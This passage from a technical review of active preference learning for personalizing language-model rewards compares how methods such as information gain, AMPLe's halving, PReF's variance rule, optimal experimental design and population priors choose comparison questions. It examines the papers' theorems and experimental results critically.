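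Information gain loses much of its advantage when the prior is too wide. With a prior variance of 50, which matches the penalty listed for PReF, the gains for z = (0, 2) and z = (0, 0.1) are 0.60 and 0.05, so their ratio falls from about 185 to 11. Under such a prior, almost every user is decisive, so near-duplicates look more useful than they are. Houlsby and colleagues also found that information gain did badly on the first few questions in some datasets. They suspected that settings they had fixed in advance were the cause, and suggested choosing those questions at random.

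### Bıyık and colleagues' comparison with robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain against volume removal on four robot tasks: a simple simulated system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. As in PReF, the reward was a weighted sum of features, but users compared movements instead of text. They first proved that asking the user to compare two identical movements is optimal under volume removal. They say volume removal had worked in earlier studies because the optimizer usually got stuck before finding that solution.

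They then simulated 100 users with random weights. Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal on all four tasks. Adding an "About Equal" button helped volume removal, because a pair of identical movements was then no longer an optimal question, but information gain still performed better. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on the questions chosen by information gain, especially early on.

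The human study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulators and 12 for the robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs whose options people said they could not tell apart, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant for driving and tossing. On those two tasks, participants also preferred the movement built from the weights learned using information gain.

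This is good evidence that the dropped term matters to real people. But the groups were small, and the features were quantities like speed and distance, which are easier to see than the difference between two paragraphs. A longer paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same outcome with the same study design, so it is probably not an independent replication.

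### AMPLe: halving with a step-shaped likelihood

Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning (AMPLe), the method of Oh and colleagues, applies halving to language models. It also changes the likelihood to one for which halving is the right criterion. The weights lie on the simplex, and the prior is uniform. In place of the sigmoid, AMPLe uses a step:

likelihood of answer a = 1 − γ if a w·z > 0, and γ if a w·z < 0,

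where γ is a floor between 0 and 0.5. Every w that agrees with an answer gains by the same factor, whether it agrees strongly or barely. The floor keeps a single mistake from ruling out the true weights, which would happen with γ = 0.

To choose the next question, AMPLe computes the overall probability of each answer to a candidate pair and scores the pair by the smaller probability. The highest possible score is 0.5, reached when both answers are equally likely.

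In the conciseness and formality example, AMPLe works much like binary search. The two weights sum to 1, so only conciseness's share is unknown, and it starts out uniform between 0 and 1. The lease pair's boundary is at a share of 0.58. With γ = 0.1, the two answers have probabilities of 43% and 57%, so the pair scores 0.43. The pair with z = (0.1, −0.6) has its boundary at 0.86 and scores 0.21, so AMPLe shows the lease pair. If the user picks A, the probability that the share is above 0.58 rises from 42% to 87%. The ideal next pair has its boundary at the new median, 0.76, where conciseness counts about 3.2 times as much as formality.

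The final estimate is the peak of this posterior. Each contradicted answer lowers the posterior by the same factor, so the peak is the region of weights that contradicts the fewest answers, whatever the value of γ. This probably explains why results barely changed when Oh and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.3.

**The non-convergence theorem.** Oh and colleagues justify the step with the theorem mentioned earlier, that the ordinary update may never converge on the true weights. They prove it with a single example, in which the true weights are (0.1, 0.9) and the user always picks the response with the higher reward. One pair in the pool has z = (−4, 1). All the others have z = (−1, 0), which means the second response is better on the first feature and equal on the second feature, so the user always picks the second response in those pairs.

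The update in the proof, however, uses a sigmoid with a reliability of 1 (τ = 1), which gives a user with a first weight of 0.1 only a 52% chance of making that choice. If the user makes it every time, the update therefore raises the estimated first weight, and if the repeated pair appears at least 19 times as often as the other, the estimate ends at (1, 0).

The example depends on pairing a perfectly consistent user with a likelihood that assumes a noisy one. The ordinary estimate does converge when the reliability is correct and the pairs are varied enough to identify w, so the theorem does not show that the sigmoid is the wrong shape. The step function also fails to recover the true weights here. It gives the same likelihood to every first weight below 0.2, and a random choice among them is off by about 0.07 on average, so the proof's conclusion of zero expected error does not follow.

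**The convergence theorem.** A second theorem covers AMPLe itself. The pool's boundaries divide the simplex into small regions, and the theorem bounds the probability that the estimate is further from the true weights than the width of a region. The bound decreases with every answer. The theorem requires γ to exceed the user's highest error rate on any pair in the pool, which is hard to satisfy. Ana goes against her own weights 45% of the time on the pair with z = (0.1, −0.6), so γ would have to exceed 0.45. Each answer would then change the odds by a factor of at most 1.2.

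The main text also claims that the bound falls to zero, but this claim appears in neither the formal statement in the appendix nor the result it relies on, from Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*. Nowak warns that plain halving can become slow once a single candidate holds most of the probability, because every answer is then predictable. His fix is to choose at random between two neighboring questions with strongly opposed predictions, and he proves that the error then shrinks exponentially. AMPLe does not use this fix. The guarantee for plain halving in Nowak's longer paper is even weaker, because with a uniform prior over more than two candidates, the bound on the error probability is at least one and so rules nothing out.

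In practice, the estimate may work under weaker assumptions than the theorem requires. If pairs are drawn at random from a fixed pool and the user answers every pair correctly more than half the time, the region that contradicts the fewest answers will eventually be the correct one.

Oh and colleagues tested halving and random selection, each with both the step update and the sigmoid update. In the assistant task, the reward functions scored harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. In the summary task, two scored general quality and one scored faithfulness. For each task, they generated 320 responses to one prompt and sampled 1,000 pairs. After ten answers, a language model that takes weights as input wrote responses using each method's estimated weights. Responses from AMPLe, which combines halving with the step update, won 75.7% of comparisons against random selection with the step update,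 83.9% against halving with the sigmoid, and 82.4% against random selection with the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, halving won only 47.6% of comparisons against random selection.

The next table gives the share of pairs on which the estimated and true weights predicted different choices, again after ten answers. The noisy users made mistakes on about 10% of the assistant pairs and 20% of the summary pairs.

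| Task and user | Halving, step (AMPLe) | Random, step | Halving, sigmoid | Random, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, consistent | 2.7% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Assistant, noisy | 4.0% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Summary, consistent | 1.2% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 19.4% |
| Summary, noisy | 8.7% | 21.8% | 24.3% | 14.1% |

AMPLe is best in every row, but neither of its two changes reliably helps on its own. For noisy users and random pairs, the step was worse than the sigmoid after ten answers, presumably because it ignores the size of the difference between the responses. By 20 answers it was slightly better. On the summaries, halving with the sigmoid was worse than random selection, and its error was still about 25% after 20 answers. A likely cause is that it favors near-duplicates, which should be common among 320 responses to one prompt, although assuming the wrong reliability may also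 have contributed.

The AMPLe experiments have no information-gain baseline. Under the step likelihood, halving and information gain rank pairs identically, so AMPLe's success doesn't favor one over the other. The missing comparison is with information gain under a sigmoid whose reliability the system estimates. That method would be the more natural choice for a system that already fits Bradley-Terry weights, and Bıyık and colleagues' results suggest it would do well.

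The users were also simulated, and their answers came from the same reward functions that AMPLe used to model them, so phi was exactly right. Oh and colleagues picked the main test weights where the pool's boundaries are dense, to make the methods easier to compare. AMPLe also did best for other weights across the simplex. Estimates were less accurate when every question used a new prompt, as it would in ordinary use. With four reward functions, the estimates converged within 20 answers for consistent users and 40 for noisy ones, which is a lot of questions for a real person to answer.

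### Why systems choose one question at a time

All of these methods are greedy, meaning that they choose the best pair for the next question without considering later ones. The ideal plan would be a tree that specifies which pair to show after every possible sequence of answers. Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without noise, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

Planning a few questions ahead is possible but takes much more computation. To plan two questions, the system updates the posterior for both possible answers to each of the N first pairs and scores all N pairs after each update, for a total of 2N² scores. With a pool of 1,000 pairs, that is two million scores, compared with a thousand for choosing one question at a time. Planning three questions takes 4N³ scores, or four billion.

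The benefit is probably small, because information has diminishing returns. For a fixed set of pairs, an answer adds less on average when the system already has other answers, a property called submodularity. Bıyık and colleagues use it to argue that greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the information of the best sequence of the same length, and at least 95% if it can ask three times as many questions. The theorem they cite is about sets chosen in advance, and they do not give the further argument needed to extend it to pairs chosen after each answer. For noise-free halving, Nowak cites results that do cover adaptive choices. They show that greedy selection needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best tree, where N is now the number of candidate weight vectors.

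With a language model, planning ahead is also difficult in practice if the pairs are responses to the user's own prompts, because the pool of pairs for the next question does not exist until the user types a prompt.

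## Choosing and producing pairs with confidence ellipsoids and optimal design

PReF chooses the pair whose estimated reward difference could be most wrong, rather than computing information gain. This takes one matrix and a short multiplication per pair. The same matrix gives the most uncertain direction of w before any candidate responses exist, so a system can also generate two responses that differ along that direction instead of searching for a pair.

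### The largest error on a pair

For a pair with feature difference z, the current estimate ŵ predicts a reward difference of ŵ·z, while the user's true difference is w·z. Shenfeld and colleagues score the pair by the largest gap between the two over a confidence set C:

U(z) = max |w·z − ŵ·z|, over all w in C.

A confidence set is a region calculated from the answers so that it contains the true weights with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever those weights are. PReF's set comes from Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. In a logistic bandit, a system repeatedly picks an option and gets a yes-or-no reply whose probability is the sigmoid of a weighted sum. In the form PReF uses, the set contains every w for which

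(w − ŵ)ᵀ H(w) (w − ŵ) ≤ γ².

The left side is a squared distance from ŵ that gives more weight to directions the answers have already tested. The radius γ grows in proportion to the number of bases and slowly with the number of answers.

The difficulty is that H is the Hessian at the w under test, not at the estimate. The slope of the sigmoid changes with w, so the measure of distance changes from point to point and the region is not an ellipsoid. Finding the largest error would mean checking one w after another. PReF therefore replaces H(w) with H(ŵ), the matrix whose inverse is the Laplace covariance Sigma. The region becomes an ellipsoid centered on ŵ (an ellipse, with two weights), and the maximum has a formula:

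1. Write v = w − ŵ. The error is |v·z|, and the constraint is vᵀHv ≤ ζ², where ζ is the radius of the new region.
2. Let u = H^(1/2) v. This turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ζ, and the error becomes |u·(H^(−1/2) z)|.
3. Over a ball, a dot product is largest when u is parallel to the other vector. The maximum is ζ times the length of H^(−1/2) z.

So U(z) = ζ √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Because ζ is the same for every pair in a given round, the system only has to find the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z. This quantity equals zᵀΣz, the variance of the reward difference under the Laplace approximation.

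The replacement badly weakens the guarantee. Shenfeld and colleagues give ζ an extra factor of e^d, where d is the number of bases. This factor is about 400 for six bases and 3,000 for eight. The proof in their appendix supports only a weaker bound, whose exponent also contains γ/√β. With the listed penalty of β = 0.02, γ = 1 and the smallest possible values for the other constants, the factor in this weaker bound multiplies the radius by nearly two trillion. An ellipsoid that wide is useless for locating w. The ranking of pairs is unaffected because it does not depend on ζ.

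However, using H(ŵ) can change the ranking in another way. The earlier user gave one answer to z = (2, 0) under the prior N(0, I), so ŵ = (0.52, 0). With a radius of 2, the original region extends 1.97 above the estimate of w₁, while the ellipsoid extends only 1.50. The original region extends further because a large w₁ makes the user's answer predictable, which reduces the curvature there. Both extend 2 in the direction of w₂. The pair z = (1.1, 0) therefore ranks above z = (0, 1) with the original region (2.17 against 2) but below it with the ellipsoid (1.65 against 2).

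### The factor that PReF's rule drops

With a Gaussian posterior, information gain also has a short approximation. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. If ŵ stays fixed, an answer to the pair changes H to H + sigmoid′(ŵ·z) z zᵀ. By a standard identity, adding s z zᵀ to H multiplies its determinant by 1 + s zᵀH⁻¹z. The entropy therefore falls by

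½ log(1 + sigmoid′(ŵ·z) zᵀ Sigma z).

This formula contains PReF's score, zᵀ Sigma z, and the factor sigmoid′(ŵ·z), which equals p(1 − p) for a predicted probability p. PReF includes this factor in H for the answers the user has already given but omits it for the candidate pair, where it would lower the score of a pair with a predictable answer.

Suppose the estimate is ŵ = (2, 0) and Sigma is diagonal, with variances 0.5 and 0.3. PReF's rule ranks z = (2, 0) above z = (0, 2), with scores of 2.0 and 1.2. But under the estimate, the user would pick the first response about 98% of the time in the first pair and 50% of the time in the second. The approximate gains are 0.017 nats for the first pair and 0.131 for the second. Numerical integration over the same Gaussian gives 0.033 and 0.108, so the formula overstates the difference but ranks the pairs correctly.

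The rule would also repeat this mistake, because a predictable answer adds almost nothing to H and so leaves the first pair's variance high. If the estimate stayed at (2, 0), the system would ask about that pair's direction 19 times before the score fell below 1.2.

PReF's score always rises as the responses differ more, but the approximate gain rises and then falls. For pairs of the form (k, 0) in this example, the gain is highest at k = 1.2, where the predicted probability is 92%. Beyond that, it falls because a larger difference mostly makes the answer more predictable.

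Halving has roughly the opposite weakness, since it selects near-duplicates. PReF's rule avoids them, because shrinking z to a tenth of its length cuts the score to a hundredth, but it can select pairs where the choice is obvious. At the start, when ŵ is zero, the factor is 0.25 for every pair, so leaving it out does no harm. The problem appears as the estimate grows, and one multiplication per pair could fix it.

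### Volume, total variance and longest axis

Choosing the pair with the highest approximate gain is a case of optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to make the resulting estimates precise. A covariance matrix has many entries, so a design needs a single number to minimize. The usual choices have letters for names:

- D-optimal design minimizes the determinant of Sigma, and so the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.
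- A-optimal design minimizes the trace, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights.
- E-optimal design minimizes the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the ellipsoid's longest axis.

The table applies them to the example above, with the sigmoid′ factor included.

| Question asked | Variances of w₁ and w₂ | Determinant (D) | Trace (A) | Largest eigenvalue (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
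| None | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| z = (2, 0) | 0.483, 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.783 | 0.483 |
| z = (0, 2) | 0.500, 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.731 | 0.500 |

D- and A-optimal design both select (0, 2). E-optimal design selects (2, 0), even with the factor, because only that question shortens the longest axis. Like E-optimal design, PReF's rule targets the largest remaining uncertainty, even when one answer would reduce it only slightly.

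D-optimal design is particularly useful with learned bases because its choice of question doesn't depend on their scales, which are partly an accident of training. For example, halving the scores on the second basis and doubling its weight leaves every reward unchanged, but it raises the variance of w₂ from 0.3 to 1.2 and makes w₂ the ellipsoid's longest axis. This rescaling can change which question minimizes the trace or the largest eigenvalue, but not which minimizes the determinant, because it multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every question.

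Two further criteria concern predictions instead of weights. G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over all pairs, and V-optimal design minimizes the average variance over a list of predictions the designer cares about. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that D- and G-optimal design lead to the same plan. The theorem covers the ideal share of questions for each pair when every answer is equally noisy, but not the choice of a single question with a sigmoid. If (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the only pairs in the example, G-optimal design selects (2, 0) next and D-optimal design selects (0, 2).

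Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal design use only the width of each pair's confidence interval, not its location. A wide interval for w·z that lies entirely above zero is enough to tell which response the person prefers, while a narrow one that includes zero is not. Predicting every preference correctly requires each interval to be narrower than the distance from w·z to zero. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the width by |w·z| and choose questions that shrink the largest ratio. They report that their methods need fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

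The objection applies fully to PReF's rule but less to D-optimal design with the sigmoid′ factor, which depends on where the interval lies. Their alternative may also ask too many questions about near-ties, because the ratio grows without limit as w·z approaches zero. A user loses very little when a system gets a near-tie wrong, so personalization doesn't require predicting every preference correctly.

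Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, test the effect of the missing factor, p(1 − p), fairly directly, although for reward models shared by a whole population. They compared eight selection methods on two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, using responses from three language models and labels from existing reward models. One method was D-optimal design with p(1 − p), and another maximized the same determinant without it. The version with the factor ranked responses more accurately for the same number of labels, picked better responses from sets of 500, and varied less between runs.

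That supports keeping the factor, but the setting differs considerably from a new user with six weights. The method worked on the last layer of a neural network, which the researchers retrained after every batch of at least 125 labels. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. With fixed bases, the reward is exactly linear in w, and the remaining approximation is using ŵ to predict p. This is least reliable in the first few questions, when ŵ may be far from w.

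### Turning a direction into two responses

All these scores rank feature differences, but the user needs two pieces of text to compare. The three main ways to get them are to steer generation toward a target, search a pool, and write one response for each of two plausible users.

The PReF paper describes producing a pair by steering a model. Among vectors z of a given length, zᵀ Sigma z is largest for the top eigenvector of Sigma, ν, which lies along the longest axis of the ellipsoid. The system uses inference-time alignment, which steers a model's outputs without changing the model's weights, to write one response with phi = ½ν and another with phi = −½ν, so that their difference is ν. For example, if the two bases are conciseness and formality and the system is least sure about the user's weight on conciseness, it writes a terse answer and a wordy one with the same formality.

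In practice, alignment methods usually maximize a score rather than hit a chosen point in feature space. A system can generate one response with high ν·phi and another with low ν·phi, but this doesn't keep formality equal between them. Setting the targets at ±½ν also assumes that typical scores are near zero. If every answer to a prompt scores between 3 and 5 on some basis, no answer will score −½. Since z depends only on the difference, the system can instead aim for points on either side of the prompt's average score.

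The update should use the measured difference phi(y₁) − phi(y₂), because the responses the model writes may not match the target difference. zᵀ Sigma z scales with the square of the difference, so if the two responses differ by half as much as planned, it is a quarter of its planned value.

Some directions cannot be reached, however well the steering works. If one basis rewards conciseness and another rewards thorough detail, few responses can raise both at once. Trying to steer in that direction will produce a weak difference, or a strange response that differs in some other way. It is better to score the pairs the system can produce. If no realistic responses differ along a direction, the weight in that direction cannot affect which response is best, so there is no reason to learn it.

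Searching a pool handles this automatically, because every candidate already exists. The system generates, say, 50 responses to the prompt, computes phi for each, and scores all 1,225 pairs. Multiplying every phi by Sigma^(1/2) stretches the space along the uncertain directions, and PReF's score for a pair is the squared distance between its two points in that stretched space. The rule therefore picks the two responses that are furthest apart there. One of them could easily be an outlier, such as a garbled or off-topic response, which is another reason to include the sigmoid′ factor.

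Scoring the actual pairs in a pool by zᵀ Sigma z also avoids dependence on the arbitrary scale of the learned bases, because rescaling a basis changes z and Sigma in ways that cancel. The top eigenvector and the E-optimal choice both depend on that scale.

The third way is to draw two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, from the posterior and generate the best response for each, y₁ and y₂. If y₁ is the best available response under w₁, then w₁·z cannot be negative. Likewise, if y₂ is the best under w₂, then w₂·z cannot be positive. Two users with these weights would therefore prefer different responses, unless one or both were indifferent. Each response also suits a user with plausible weights, unlike a response written to score as low as possible on some direction.

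Two samples from a narrow posterior may lead to almost the same response. Tung and colleagues, working on delivery robots, reduce this problem with the varied subset of weight vectors mentioned earlier, which they build one vector at a time using cosine similarity. With a subset of ten, a language model would generate ten responses per question, leaving only 45 pairs to search.

The third method seems the best default when a system has to write its own pairs. Searching a pool is better when many varied responses are already available, as in a questionnaire that every new user takes.

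### Choosing the prompt

The prompt limits how much two responses can differ. Answers to a question about the capital of Peru can differ in length, but not much in confidence or politeness. In PReF's main text, the system draws a prompt at random and then selects a pair of responses to it. The algorithm in the appendix selects the prompt and the pair together. The joint choice has a selection score at least as good, because it considers every pair the other method could have considered.

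Tung and colleagues make a similar joint choice of the robot's map and a pair of routes. An inner search finds the most informative pair of routes on a given map, and an outer search looks for the map whose best pair is most informative. Evaluating a map is slow, so they fit a statistical model that predicts the information gain from the map's features. They then evaluate the map with the highest sum of predicted gain and a bonus for uncertainty. A language-model system with a fixed list of prompts could more simply generate the responses and compute phi once, store the results, and score every stored pair for each new user.

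The drawback is that the user has to read answers to questions they did not ask. An assistant that learns from ordinary use cannot choose the prompts, only whether a prompt is worth a comparison and which two responses to show.

Shen, Sun and Ton also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 500 prompts and ten responses each, this increased the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to many millions, and every method became more efficient. This gain in efficiency may not carry over to personal preferences. Ana might prefer a response about leases to one about tax because she is moving house, and the system would attribute her choice to the style of the response.

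### Batches and single questions

Sometimes a system has to choose several pairs before it receives any answers, such as when it prepares a questionnaire or generates the next responses while the user reads the current ones. Taking the highest-scoring pairs does not work well, because the top few are often nearly the same.

Under the prior N(0, I), with ŵ = 0, three pairs with z = (2, 0), (1.9, 0.1) and (0, 1.5) have zᵀ Sigma z values of 4, 3.62 and 2.25. The two highest-scoring pairs test almost the same thing. Instead of asking both, the system can choose (2, 0), add its expected curvature to H, and recalculate the scores. It can do this before the user answers because, as long as ŵ stays fixed, the curvature does not depend on which response the user picks. The variance of w₁ falls to 0.5 and the remaining scores become 1.82 and 2.25, so the second question is (0, 1.5).

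In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a system collects candidate comparisons until their information, measured by a determinant, has grown by a fixed proportion. It then uses a greedy D-optimal rule to choose which ones to show. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), the system chooses a whole batch at once. It first gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, which makes the problem continuous, and then rounds the weights to get a set of distinct pairs. Developers can also divide the candidates into groups and allow at most one from each, for example to avoid asking about the same prompt twice. Rounding can change the balance of the design, so the paper states its guarantee for the pairs actually selected.

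ŵ and the predicted probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so later questions cannot use earlier answers. Shen, Sun and Ton tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, and D-optimal selection worked better with the smaller ones. Part of the reason may be their shortcut for choosing a batch. It scores each pair separately by p(1 − p) zᵀ M⁻¹ z, where M is the information in the entire candidate pool. Unlike the greedy method, it does not recalculate the scores after each choice.

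A single user answers so few questions that one batch of ten may include them all. Refitting six weights takes very little computation, so the system should update after every answer unless generating the next pair would keep the user waiting. In that case, it can prepare two pairs while the user considers each question, one for each possible answer.

### PReF's tests with simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues' Attributes dataset uses seven known attributes, such as length and humor, each with two opposite traits. Each simulated user likes two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o played each user and judged the same 100 pairs of responses, seeing each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position would cancel out. The responses were written to show different traits, so one might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident.

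Active selection suits such data. If the traits for each response are drawn at random, about 23% of pairs contain no deliberate trait from either attribute a given user cares about. Random selection would include these pairs, even though most of them reveal little about the user's weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues report a test in which 15 chosen answers matched more than 40 random ones, but they do not name the dataset. It could be either Attributes or their augmented version of PRISM. In both, they estimated each new user's weights from pairs that GPT-4o had already judged in that user's role. They describe 80 such pairs per user in Attributes and about 60 on average in PRISM. So the test probably selected pairs from a small pool, which leaves the idea of generating responses along the top eigenvector mostly untested. A pool this small also limits how much any selection rule can gain, since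 40 random answers would cover at least half of it.

PReF compared its rule only with random selection. The comparison is good evidence that choosing pairs by variance helps when phi is learned and the users are simulated, but there is no evidence that PReF's rule is better than information gain, or even than the same rule with the sigmoid′ factor restored.

The next table adds Pluralistic Alignment (PAL) to the earlier comparison of PReF with variational preference learning (VPL) on Attributes. PAL represents the user as a point in a learned space and scores a response by its distance from that point. As before, it is unclear whether the values are AUC-ROC or win rates.

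| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The 95% intervals extend about two points either way, so PReF's lead over VPL is probable after ten answers and clear after 20. Each method had the same number of tuning attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues do not state whether VPL and PAL received the chosen pairs or random ones, so the table does not show how much of PReF's lead comes from its linear model and how much from its choice of pairs.

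With fewer than ten answers, PReF also had an AUC-ROC 10% to 15% higher than that of a single shared reward model on both datasets. Its responses beat unpersonalized ones more often with a language model as judge, and the win rate improved by about 10% on PRISM and over 25% on Attributes. Larger reward networks and more training data improved its predictions.

### Optimal design for personalized images

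*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) presents ED-PBRL, a system that learns which style of image a person likes and plans its questions before the user answers any. It builds a text prompt in six steps, starting with the subject and then adding phrases for qualities such as style, composition and lighting. At each step, the user sees images from four partial prompts and picks the best. The reward is again w·phi, but phi is now a 768-number embedding of the prompt from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space.

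The design is difficult because the information in a choice depends on the user's choice probabilities, which depend on the unknown w, and because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with the number of steps.

For the first problem, Schacht and colleagues set each of the four probabilities to 1/4. The information in a question is then the spread of the four options around their average, which for two options would be ¼ z zᵀ. They note that one half is the exact average probability for two options if the prior on w is a centered Gaussian. But the information depends on p(1 − p), and under the prior N(0, I) the average of p(1 − p) for z = (2, 0) is 0.15, not the 0.25 that p = 1/2 would give. The approximation therefore overstates the value of large differences, much as PReF's rule does. An adaptive version of ED-PBRL collects a batch of answers, estimates w, and uses the estimated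 probabilities to plan the next batch.

For the second problem, they use four policies instead of choosing individual prompts. Each policy is a set of probabilities for picking phrases, and they optimize how often each policy uses each phrase at each step. The number of unknowns then grows with the size of the vocabulary rather than the number of possible prompts. The objective is concave, so an iterative method can find the global optimum. This took about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 5,000 phrases. The main experiments use V-optimal design to predict differences between phrases in the same category precisely, which directs the questions toward differences the system can produce.

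Schacht and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound assumes that the squared length of w is at most one over the penalty and that the estimate is already close to the truth. With their penalty of 100, w could be no longer than 0.1. The true weights in their synthetic tests came from embeddings normalized to length 1, so the theorem does not cover those tests, although ED-PBRL still estimated the weights more accurately than random exploration did.

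In the larger experiment, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users who wanted one of ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices, the weights learned with ED-PBRL correctly predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for random exploration and 25% for guessing. ED-PBRL was 28 points better than random exploration for cyberpunk but 23 points worse for forest scenes, and it did worse in three of the ten styles overall. If the styles are treated as a sample, a 95% interval for the average advantage runs from about −3 to 21 points, which leaves some doubt about whether the design helps in general.

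Another version replaces the fixed vocabulary with four small language models that write the image prompts. Schacht and colleagues trained them with the determinant of the information matrix as the reward, and the four models learned to write clearly different kinds of prompt. The same approach could train a text model to produce informative pairs, although no human or simulated user answered the resulting questions in this experiment.

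The scale also differs from PReF's. ED-PBRL used 300 answers, collected in fifty rounds of six choices, and its accuracy was already near 60% after ten rounds, or 60 answers. It estimates 768 weights and follows a plan fixed in advance, so it has far more to estimate and fewer opportunities to adjust than a system that estimates six or eight weights and updates after every answer.

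## Using earlier users as the prior for a new one

The examples so far mostly gave every new user the same uninformed prior, centered on zero, with equal variances and no correlation between the weights. But when a new user arrives, the system has already fitted weights for everyone in its training data, and a prior fitted to that population of weights can replace the uninformed one. The choice of prior matters most at the start because, as *Agentic-Priors* (2026) points out, the prior is the system's only information about a user until that user makes a choice.

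### A Gaussian fitted to the population

The simplest version uses N(m, S) as the prior, where m and S are the mean and covariance of the training users' weights. The only changes to PReF are that the penalty in its loss becomes ½(w − m)ᵀS⁻¹(w − m) and S⁻¹ replaces the prior precision in H.

The mean of earlier users' weights, m, reflects what most of them agree on. A prior centered on zero gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, while one centered on m should start out roughly as accurate as a shared reward model. Centering the prior on m might have prevented the early dip in accuracy in Barreto and colleagues' test, where personal weights fitted to five answers predicted choices worse than the shared reward did.

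The covariance lets an answer about one weight inform another. Suppose people who like examples also tend to like analogies, so that the two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The user compares two responses that differ only in their use of examples, and the answer halves the variance of the first weight. The variance of the second falls to

1 − 0.8² × (1 − 0.5) = 0.68,

although the system has asked nothing about analogies. The estimate moves too: if the weight on examples rises by 0.5, the weight on analogies rises by 0.4.

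The prior also changes which pair is most informative. The table gives the information gain, in nats, for three pairs whose feature differences are about equally long.

| z | Mean (0, 0), no correlation | Mean (0, 0), correlation 0.8 | Mean (3, 3), correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| (1.4, 1.4) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| (1.4, −1.4) | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The three pairs are equally good if users' weights on examples and analogies are uncorrelated. If the weights are correlated, the best question is whether the user likes examples and analogies together, since that is mostly how users differ. When nearly everyone likes both, as in the last column, the answer is over 99% predictable, so the system should instead ask the user to choose between them. A system with an uninformed prior would have to use some of its questions to learn this.

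When m and S are fitted to the training users' estimated weights, noise in those estimates makes the population look more spread out than it is, while an L2 penalty on the weights has the opposite effect. A hierarchical model accounts for both by estimating everyone's weights together with m and S. Estimating S also requires enough earlier users. With six bases, S has 21 separate entries, and with only 20 users, two unrelated weights will typically show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. The system would then infer one taste from another, unrelated one. Because m and S describe weights on a specific set of bases, they need to be fitted again if phi is retrained.

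*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the population's center without its covariance. It learns starting weights for all users and adapts them to each user by gradient descent. Each step moves w only along the feature differences the user has judged, so an answer about examples would leave the weight on analogies at its starting value.

### Pep: correlations among stated preferences

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn such correlations from complete preference profiles. Their method, Pep (renamed CAPE in a later version), uses questions about criteria rather than pairs of responses. For example, a user might rate, from 1 to 5, how much they want a conversational tone, or reply that they have no strong preference.

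A task has 20 to 30 possible criteria, of which a given user cares about two to four. Pep keeps the 15 most relevant. Before any new user arrives, it fits a Bayesian linear regression for each criterion, which predicts a person's value from whichever of the other 14 are known. Then, for a new user:

1. The system scores the criteria it has not asked about and picks one.
2. The user answers, and the regressions update their predictions for the rest.
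3. After five questions, the system fills in the remaining criteria from the predictions and gives the whole profile to a language model, which writes the response.

In one example, the question for two users is why someone might walk to work. One user wants a conversational tone, so Pep next asks about humor. The other strongly rejects that tone, so Pep asks about formal definitions.

Bose and colleagues tested Pep with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. GPT-4.1 judged how well each response matched the user's true profile. The table scales these scores so that a response written without preference information gets 0% and one written from the complete profile gets 100%. The reinforcement-learning baseline is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions and rewarded for the quality of the final response.

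| Method | Medical | Math | Social | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Pep, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

The population average is a more useful baseline than reinforcement learning, which it beat on three of the four datasets without asking the user any questions. Asking five questions gained about five points over that average, less than the 12-point lead over reinforcement learning that Bose and colleagues emphasize. The gain depended on the correlations. When the researchers removed them, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked.

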